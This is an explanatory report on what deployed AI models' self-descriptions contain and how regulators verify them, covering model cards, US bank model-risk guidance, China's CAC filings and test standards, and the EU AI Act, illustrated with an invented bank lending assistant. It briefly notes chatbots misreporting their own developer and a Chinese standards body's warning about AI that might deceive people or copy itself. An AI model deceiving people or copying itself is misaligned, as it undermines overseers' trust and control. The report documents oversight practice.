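# What a Deployed AI Model's Self-Description Should Contain and How to Verify It

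## What a model's self-description is and who reads it

An AI model's self-description is the document, or set of documents, in which the people responsible for a model state what it is, what it does and what could go wrong with it. It typically names the developer and the version, describes the training data, reports test results, and lists the uses the developer intended and some it advises against. Some fit on a page, while others are long files that only auditors and officials read. Governments increasingly ask for them. China makes companies submit one to a regulator, the European Union makes them keep one ready for inspection, and US bank supervisors have wanted banks to write them since at least 2000.

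It is called a self-description because it comes from the side that builds or runs the model, usually the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a model or system and places it on the market. The deployer, such as a bank or an employer, uses it in its own work and often writes its own description to supplement the provider's.

Advertising covers some of the same ground, but an advertiser chooses its subjects, while the writer of a self-description is supposed to cover unflattering ones too, such as error rates and unsuitable uses. A self-description can still be promotional. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM for describing AI services, warns that suppliers who choose their own metrics and test conditions may choose those that make the service look good.

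A user manual is narrower because it explains how to operate a product, whereas a self-description should help a reader decide whether to use or permit the product at all. The European Union's *Preparing technical documentation*, a guide for manufacturers of ordinary goods, lists eleven items for the product file. The label and user instructions come last, after the risk assessment and the list of technical standards.

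A chatbot's answers about itself do not count as its self-description either, since the model generates them like any other text and nobody at the company has vouched for them. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models, 11 of which named the wrong developer, and *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists similar confusions about a model's abilities and version.

### From bank files to model cards

Banks wrote such files long before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a bulletin that discussed credit score modeling (OCC, 2026). The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) was addressed to the chief executives of all national banks. Credit scoring by computer was routine by then, and the agency had seen banks suffer serious harm after relying on wrong estimates or reading too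 much into correct ones.

As part of its remedy, the OCC said each bank should keep a catalog of its models and their uses. The file on each model should summarize the method and the reasons for choosing it, describe the model's uses and limits, name the people who built it, and report the results of validation, which is testing by people who did not build the model. The strictest banks required enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to rebuild it exactly. The OCC wanted a "corporate memory" that would remain after the people who understood the model had left.

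The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after its cover letter, kept that purpose and widened the audience. It said the file should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, its limits and its assumptions. Because developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, the guidance told banks to provide incentives for doing it properly.

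Product safety law supplied a second template for AI documents. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer prepares a technical file before selling a product, shows it to the authorities on request and keeps it for ten years. The file must show that the product meets the law's requirements, not just describe the product. A related document, the supplier's declaration of conformity, is a written assurance that a product meets a standard. Arnold and colleagues recount that for many consumer goods in the United States, the manufacturer may run the tests and sign the declaration itself. A laboratory accepted by the safety regulator must test children's products.

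The IBM team modeled its FactSheets on the supplier's own declaration and wanted them to be voluntary at first. It argued that compulsory outside checks against immature requirements could stifle a young industry, and that customers could reproduce the results themselves if the metrics were precise enough. The proposal relies heavily on the second argument, which holds only where a customer has the means to rerun the test.

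The idea of a standard document for machine learning took hold in 2018. That March, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a datasheet for the data that developers use to train and test models, like the sheet that comes with every capacitor in electronics and gives its operating characteristics and test results. The paper's questions fall into seven groups: why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labeled it, what others should and should not use it for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it.

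Gebru and colleagues revised their datasheet questions after trials with product teams at two large technology companies. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the others. On advice from lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the underlying facts instead. They worded every question to discourage a simple yes or no. Even so, they did not intend a datasheet as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

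Model cards followed in October. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each trained model. It has nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors (the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect results)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
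- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" puts the most emphasis on breaking down results by group, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people. In its sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, the detector was wrong much more often when it reported a smile on an older man's face than when it reported one in other groups. A second card compares two versions of a program that flags abusive comments. The first did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one gave more equitable results, which is why the researchers wanted a new card with every release. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubted that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards. They also recommended third-party audits.

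A model card describes one model, while a FactSheet covers a whole service, which may combine several models. Arnold and colleagues chose the wider scope because safe components can add up to an unsafe system, and vice versa. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), however, still calls the model card the primary format for documenting AI models and credits its popularity to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The study also found that developers write mostly about what a model can do and how reliable it is. The large AI companies now publish a system card with each new model, a longer report that mainly covers the model's abilities and safety tests.

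### A bank's lending assistant

An invented case shows what such a document contains. A bank runs a lending assistant on its website. Customers talk to a chat front end, which explains the bank's loans and takes applications. Behind it sits a credit-scoring model, which the bank built itself and which estimates how risky each applicant is. The chat runs on a language model that the bank bought from a technology company. The bank is therefore the developer of one half of its product and a customer for the other. Its description of the assistant has seven sentences:

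1. The chat runs on model X, version 3, unaltered.
2. The bank trained the scoring model on 1.2 million of its own loan files from 2015 to 2024.
3. The scoring model ranks borrowers by risk with an AUC of 0.81.
4. The scoring model does not discriminate.
5. The chat refuses 95% of harmful requests.
6. A person reviews every refusal of credit.
7. The bank has taken appropriate measures to reduce risk.

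AUC, in the third sentence, stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a score ranks people. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.0, as Dirk Tasche explains in *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, published by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. With an AUC of 0.81, the bank's model ranks such a pair correctly 81 times in 100.

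Suppose two borrowers with scores of 480 and 560 defaulted, and three with scores of 520, 610 and 700 repaid, where a higher score means a safer borrower. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The borrower with 480 scored below all three repayers, and the one with 560 scored below two of them. The defaulter scored lower in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

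The name refers to a curve that gives the same number another way. If a bank treats everyone below a cut-off score as a future defaulter, it catches some share of the real defaulters (the hit rate) and wrongly flags some share of the people who repay (the false alarm rate). Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off produces the curve, and the area under it equals the probability above. Many banks instead report the accuracy ratio, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so the bank's AUC of 0.81 becomes an accuracy ratio of 0.62. In practice, accuracy ratios tend to lie between 50% and 80%, which corresponds to an AUC between 0.75 and 0.90, but according to the Basel Committee study, the range depends heavily on which borrowers are in the sample.

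AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers. If the bank doubled every borrower's estimated probability of default, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, although the estimates would now be badly off. Supervisors call the accuracy of the estimates calibration, and they test it separately. The precision of a measured AUC depends mainly on the number of defaulters in the test data, which is usually far smaller than the number of borrowers. For a model with a true AUC of 0.75, Tasche calculates that the 95% confidence interval can be as wide as 0.17 with 100 defaulters and is at most 0.017 wide with 10,000.

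The word "discriminate" may also confuse readers because it has two meanings here. Credit modelers say that a model "discriminates" well when it separates future defaulters from everyone else, and the US guidance of 2011 lists "discriminatory power" among the qualities of a good model. The third sentence says that the model does discriminate in this sense. The fourth uses the word in its ordinary sense, the unfair treatment of people because of race, sex or similar traits.

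### The four readers

Most members of the public who read this description will be loan applicants. They can use it to compare the bank with its competitors or to decide whether to trust the chat, and they can cite it if something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues expected that people affected by a model might use its card to seek remedies. Applicants have little other information. They have only black-box access to the chat, meaning they can send it inputs and read its outputs, and they learn only one result from the scoring model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This is some evidence that readers act on public documents, although people who download models are more technical than loan applicants.

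A regulator can ask for more. EU authorities may request a product's technical file, with a translation if they cannot read it, and compare the file with the legal requirements. A regulator's review can also improve the document before anyone else relies on it. Arnold and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews filings from companies that want to issue stock, comments on them and expects corrections before investors get the final prospectus.

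The firm that buys a model reads its self-description as a customer. Here that firm is the bank, which has the seller's documents on model X. It can decline to buy, write a claim into the contract, or try the product on its own cases. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require vendors to provide evidence about a model's design and intended use, test results, and a clear statement of where its use may cause problems. A model's popularity is a poor substitute for this evidence. The OCC had observed in 2000 that banks that checked vendor models often found material errors, though some bankers assumed that a model with many customers needed no checking.

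A buyer cannot count on being able to inspect a model's internals. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April, acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data and methods that a bank would have for its own model. The 2011 guidance suggested ways to assess a model without them, such as varying the inputs to see how the outputs change, or comparing the results with those of another model.

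The reviewer inside the firm sees more than any other reader. At the bank, this is a member of the validation staff, who can open the loan files, recompute the AUC and question the developers. This reviewer uses the description as a list of things to test. US supervisors call this work "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people who can get a model changed. In 2011 they said it requires a reviewer with the skill to understand the model, an incentive to find fault with it, and influence. The incentive is stronger when the reviewer is independent of the developers and is not paid less for reporting problems. To give reviewers influence, the supervisors wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

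That tradition now covers the lending assistant's scoring model but not its chat. The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, on the grounds that it is new and changing fast. The Federal Reserve leaves the bank to work out suitable controls for the chat under its own risk management.

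## China: filing a description with the regulator

China's filing rules cover the lending assistant's public-facing chat but appear to leave out its scoring model, the reverse of the US guidance. The rules grew out of the state's control of online information, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, enforces them.

The CAC runs two filing systems. One covers algorithms, such as those that rank posts or recommend videos, and companies must file within ten working days of launching the service. The other covers chatbots and other generative AI, and in practice companies must complete it before opening to the public. Both apply to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", meaning they can shape what people think or move them to act together. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews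 with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the generative AI filing generally applies to every product open to the public. Officials may also apply it to some products meant only for businesses.

### The algorithm filing

The first filing duty came with provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Despite their name, the provisions cover more than recommendation. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) lists five types of covered algorithm: those that generate content, personalize feeds, rank and select items, filter search results, or make dispatching decisions, as on a delivery platform.

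In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, extended the duty to services that generate text, voices, music, images or virtual people. The rules also apply to companies that only supply the technology. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once as the provider of its own app and website and once as a supplier to business customers.

According to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration*, the company first enters its details in the CAC's online system. Once officials have approved them, it describes the algorithm and the products that use it. It also submits four documents: a signed undertaking, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text it proposes to publish. Providers of synthetic media must then display their filing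 number on their website or app, with a link to the public entry.

That public entry contains very little. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Du (2022) looked at the first thirty entries, which the CAC released in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers on subjects such as the algorithm's basic principles and operation. The social network Weibo described its list of trending searches as the sum of search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du thought an observer with no knowledge of the algorithm could essentially have guessed this. Weibo did not publish the coefficient's value or how it measures each kind of popularity, so the description would fit many algorithms.

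The regulator receives more information than the public. Sheehan and Du found screenshots of the non-public forms in the register's user manual. A company must name every open-source and self-built dataset it used to train the algorithm, give the source of each, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It also uploads the security self-assessment as a PDF. Other pages of the form cover the algorithm's strategy, its risks and how the company prevents them, but the manual does not show the questions on those pages.

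Sheehan and Du found no sign that the filing gave the government direct access to algorithms or their code, as some observers had assumed. They also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to make full use of what it received, citing a report that employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language. They still saw some value in the register, since officials could use a rough picture of the country's influential algorithms to decide what to ask for next.

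### The generative AI filing

The CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. Article 17 only repeats the earlier duties to assess a service's security and file its algorithm, but in practice the CAC set up a separate and much harder procedure for generative AI. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed called the algorithm filing largely a formality, whereas under the new procedure the authorities repeatedly tested the model.

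The Guangzhou guide describes these steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model's safety. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
4. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

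The company has to describe its service, how its algorithm works, its training data and its content moderation. It attaches the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, its data-labeling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also provide test accounts with and without its additional moderation layer, so testers can compare the model's own answers with the filtered answers users would see.

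Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have observed many companies now merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews mostly support Sheehan. Lawyers described rounds of further training and testing before the CAC gave its approval, though they contradicted one another about, among other things, whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just pass documents on. Under Guangzhou's guide, the provincial office runs tests and passes documents on.

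The pass rate is unknown because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed. For example, academic research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again, but some may keep trying for a long time.

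### Filing a model or registering an application

Many companies connect their product to another company's model instead of building their own. If the other company has already filed the model and the product calls it directly, the company offering the product only needs to register it with the local office of the CAC. It does not have to submit a security assessment report. Once registered, it receives a number like the one for a filed model. Products already online must display the name and number of the model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

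In *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?* (2026), the lawyers Zhu and Lü explain that officials learn from registration who operates the application, which model it calls, what it offers and how the operator handles safety. They describe a company that assumed the underlying model's filing also covered its own product. Local inspectors disagreed and told the company to complete the procedure itself.

According to the lawyers Zhu and Lü, a company that has registered may need to make a full filing if it trains the model further and ends up with a model of its own. It can usually write its own prompts, connect the model to a library of documents or set the format of answers without affecting the model's status. The public rules do not specify how much fine-tuning requires a full filing. Zhu and Lü suggest checking whether the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) have changed, whether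 its abilities have changed substantially, whether the company controls it independently and who is responsible for its output.

For a bank serving customers in China, the sentence "The chat runs on model X, version 3, unaltered" would therefore have legal consequences. If it is true and model X has a filing, the bank registers the chat. If the bank has fine-tuned the model, it may have to file. Neither system appears to cover the scoring model, because it produces a number for the bank's own use, not text or images for the public, and does not recommend anything to users. The interim measures also exempt tools not offered to the public, such as a chatbot for the bank's own staff.

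By the end of 2024, companies had filed 302 generative AI services and registered 105 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. A year later, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) reports 1,245 filings and 955 registrations as of October 31, 2026, including 133 filings and 224 registrations added in September and October. Since the end of 2024, filings have grown about fourfold and registrations about ninefold.

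### The standard behind the self-assessment

Companies assess a generative AI service using a technical standard. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China later issued a national standard with the same main thresholds, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which sell or develop AI models, helped draft the national standard.

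Both versions list 31 risks in training data and in a model's answers:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting violence and spreading false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discriminatory content, such as discrimination by ethnicity, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
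- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failings of services in sensitive fields such as medicine: answers that are grossly inaccurate, and answers that are not grossly wrong but do not help the user

The company writes its own three banks of test questions. One has at least 2,000 questions that test for all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer.

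The remaining bank has at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. Without this bank, a company could pass the refusal test with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The company should update all three banks at least once a month.

The company then draws samples from its data and its question banks. The 2025 standard sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

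| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
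| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company samples the training data separately for text, images, audio and video. It checks each data source before and after collecting the data, and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

At the minimum sample sizes, a service can pass with 160 bad items among 4,000 pieces of training data, unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, and answers to 15 of 300 questions it should have refused. A model that would refuse only 93% of a very large question bank still has about a one in ten chance of reaching the 95% mark on a random sample of 300. TC260's text does not limit how many samples a company may draw before it reports a result.

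The bank's claim that its chat "refuses 95% of harmful requests" happens to match the Chinese pass mark, but such a rate may not show that a service is safe. A reader would also need to know who wrote the requests, because under this standard the company writes them.

Other subjects have no numerical target. Companies must take "technical measures" to make answers more accurate, but neither version sets a required level of accuracy. The discrimination tests check for discriminatory content, not for higher error rates among some groups of users, which model cards are meant to reveal. In 2024 TC260 also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It did not give these dangers their own category among the 31 or set a pass mark for them.

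### What officials test and what they take on trust

Officials can use the test accounts to ask their own questions and compare the answers with the company's reported results, both on refusals and on the content of answers. The CAC does not publish its test questions or methods. All the industry insiders who spoke to Bit Wise expected content control to be central. Some lawyers said the agency had outsourced the testing.

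Statements about training data depend much more on the company. The filing materials listed in the Guangzhou guide include information about the data but not the data itself. The 2025 standard does describe checks an outside evaluator could make. For data the company collected itself, the evaluator picks at least 1,000 items, looks for records of when and where the company got them, and checks 100 items for material whose owners had forbidden collection. For bought data, the evaluator reads at least 10% of the transaction records and looks for valid contracts and the seller's assurances.

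Such checks can expose missing paperwork or a forbidden web page, but not a dataset that the company left out of its records, because the evaluator samples only from what the company presents. The evaluator also reads the training records and task logs of the people who label data, and has to trust that these describe what happened.

A company may carry out the whole assessment itself or hire another firm. TC260's 2024 rules require the company to mark each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attach evidence. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. One person may sign in two of these roles. The signatures show who is responsible for the report, but all the signatories work for the company seeking approval.

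A service may keep changing after approval. Under the 2025 standard, companies should repeat their in-house assessment after important updates, and Bit Wise found signs that companies stay in contact with the CAC after launch. But the CAC's November 2026 announcement recorded only one change to an existing filing in two months. The 1,245 services probably went through many more updates, so officials must rely on companies to decide which ones matter.

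### Penalties

Authorities and app stores have acted mainly against services that skipped the procedures or carried banned content. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) quotes the store as saying that the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China. In the first half of 2024, the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators for offering unauthorized access to ChatGPT, according to *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* (Feng).

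Larger campaigns followed, including one in Shanghai in spring 2025 with six targets, among them unregistered AI services, tools that undress people in photographs, and unauthorized cloning of faces and voices. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that platforms took down about 2,700 AI agents.

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign whose main targets included unfiled and unregistered models. Xinhua reported in *First Phase of the Campaign Against AI Application Abuses* (2026) that authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents by early July. That total also includes products with weak content filters, poisoned training data or missing labels on AI-generated content, so it does not show how many had failed to file. Huawei has since added a check for generative AI filings to its app store.

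Other cases concerned the safety measures themselves. In September 2025, the CAC published ten model cases, one of which involved a Zhejiang company and the duty to assess the safety of synthetic media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. In December 2025, Chongqing's internet regulator penalized the operator of an AI platform that lacked the required security and moderation systems and whose chat produced prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025).

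There appear to be no public reports of a company being punished for a false statement in a filing. This is only weak evidence that the filings are accurate. Their full text is not public, so journalists and competitors cannot compare it with the product, and a company whose documents do not satisfy the reviewers can correct and resubmit them.

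## The European Union: a technical file kept for inspection

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, extends the technical file used in product safety law to AI. Unlike a company filing in China, the provider usually keeps its description and shows it only when an authority asks.

The Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose AI models. A high-risk system is an AI system used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as credit scoring or hiring, or as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks.

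The bank's lending assistant falls under both sets of rules. The scoring model is a high-risk system because it evaluates people's creditworthiness, and the bank counts as its provider even though it built the model for its own use. Model X, which powers the chat, is a general-purpose model, so the technology company that sells it must document it. The chat is probably not high-risk, though customers must be told they are talking to a machine. If the chat began to assess applicants, the high-risk rules would cover it too.

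### High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. No provider has yet been legally required to write a technical file for a high-risk system.

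Lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

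Many systems already in use may never need a technical file. If the bank puts its scoring model into service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the bank later changes the model's design significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining the model on newer loan records would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design does not change.

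### The nine points of Annex IV

Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to write the technical documentation before releasing a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. Like other product files, the documentation must show compliance with the law. Annex IV sets its minimum contents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes them. The examples below show what the bank might write about its scoring model.

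| Point | What the provider describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system in general, including its purpose, version, links to other software and instructions for use | The model scores loan applicants and receives their details from the chat |
| 2 | How the provider built and tested it | Where the 1.2 million loan files came from and how staff cleaned them |
| 3 | How it works and how people monitor and control it, including its limits and its accuracy for particular groups | The AUC for applicants under 25 |
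| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the bank reports AUC, and how it checks calibration |
| 5 | The risk management system | How the bank looked for unfair treatment of part-time workers |
| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime | A retraining on newer loan files |
| 7 | The official European standards applied, or the other solutions chosen | A standard on data quality |
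| 8 | A copy of the declaration of conformity | The bank's signed statement that the model complies |
| 9 | How the provider evaluates performance after release | A quarterly comparison of predicted and actual defaults |

The second point is by far the longest. It includes the design choices and the assumptions behind them, the computing resources used, and the human oversight and cybersecurity measures. The provider describes its training data in datasheets and must also include its test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

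The fourth point requires a provider to justify its choice of metrics, which partly answers the IBM team's worry about flattering metrics. But the Act sets no pass marks like those in the Chinese standard. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to technical standards, so an official can spot a missing section more easily than an inadequate result.

The bank's claim that it "has taken appropriate measures to reduce risk" would not be enough for the file, because the fifth point requires a detailed description of the risk management system. The claim resembles the law only in its wording, since the Act also uses "appropriate" for the measures a provider must take against risks.

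Smaller companies still have to cover all nine points, but they may do so in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design and outside assessors must accept. The amendment extended this option beyond small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

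### Who reads the file

For most of the listed uses, nobody outside the company has to read the file before release. The provider carries out a conformity assessment, which is the check that a system meets the law's requirements, under a procedure called internal control. It has three parts:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system follows the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements.
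3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its plans for monitoring it, match the documentation.

The provider then signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. The bank would follow this procedure for its scoring model. Internal control does not require the person checking the file to be independent of the developers, although US bank supervisors considered independence important for this kind of work.

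Biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions may need an outside assessment. Their providers can use internal control only if they have fully applied official European standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a "notified body", an independent organization that a member state has approved to assess products. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor assesses it instead.

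Besides reading the technical file, a notified body may ask for further evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training and testing data. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure. Depending on the product, this may involve an outside body, but the amendment clarifies that adding a high-risk AI system does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside body.

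Authorities normally see a technical file only after the system's release. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. A bank keeps it with the records required by financial services law, and the authority that can request it is usually the national financial supervisor. The supervisor can also get access to the training and test data. It can demand the source code if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A Chinese filing, by contrast, includes test accounts but not the training data.

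A company that gives an authority or a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, even if its AI system is sound. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

The bank will also have to send the authority one document without being asked, an assessment of how its AI affects fundamental rights. Deployers that use AI to score individuals' credit must complete this assessment before they first use the system, and notify the authority of the results. It describes the people affected, the harm they might suffer, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. Under the amendment, the bank can refer to its existing data protection assessment where the two overlap.

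### The public database

Loan applicants have no general right to see the technical file, but they can consult an EU database where providers must register high-risk systems intended for the listed uses. Each entry gives the provider's contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its input data and logic, whether it is still in use, and the countries where it is available. It also includes the declaration of conformity and, for most systems, the instructions for use.

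The instructions may be the most informative part, since under the Act they must include a system's accuracy and known limits. An applicant might find the AUC of the bank's system in the database, but not the test report behind it. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

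A provider may decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for this exemption, which rules out the bank's scoring model.

Providers must still register these exempt systems in the database. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in 2025, but the final text only reduced the information required. The provider still gives its name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition it relies on for the exemption. It no longer has to list the countries where the system is available or summarize why it considers the system not high-risk.

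A member of the public may therefore learn that a provider believes its hiring tool performs a "narrow procedural task" but not why. The provider must still document its full assessment before release, and national authorities can request it.

The amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk and which are exempt, so providers appear to have little to register until December 2027, even though it did not formally postpone the article on registration.

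### Two documents for general-purpose models

The documentation rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires providers to write one set of documents for authorities and another for companies that build products on their models. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

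Annex XI lists what the authorities can ask for:

- the model's intended tasks, release date, license and acceptable use policy
- its architecture, its number of parameters and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the design of the model and its training process, with the reasons for the main choices
- the type, origin and amount of data, how the provider selected and filtered it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias
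- the computing power and time used for training, and the known or estimated energy consumption

Article 53 adds the results of the model's evaluation. The provider keeps this documentation up to date but hands it over only on request, either to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The documents for customers, described in Annex XII, contain less information. They cover the model's tasks, permitted uses, architecture, size and license, the software it needs, and the maximum length of its inputs and outputs. They also give the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. They need not include the computing power, the energy consumption or the reasons for design choices. The provider may also protect its trade secrets.

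The customer documents must give the bank a good understanding of what model X can and cannot do. But Annex XII does not specifically require test results, so the documents may not support the bank's claim that the chat refuses 95% of harmful requests. The bank might have to run its own test.

The bank would be entitled to more if it used model X to help score applicants. It would need a written agreement with the technology company specifying the information, technical access and other help the company would provide so that the bank could comply with the high-risk rules. Since the amendment, breaking the requirement for this agreement can lead to a fine.

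Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write either document if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

A customer that changes a model can also become responsible for documentation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning by a bank would use far less. The Chinese rules do not contain a comparable figure.

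### The Model Documentation Form

Most large Western developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies.

The Code combines Annexes XI and XII in a single Model Documentation Form, which marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. For example, the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while those companies get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

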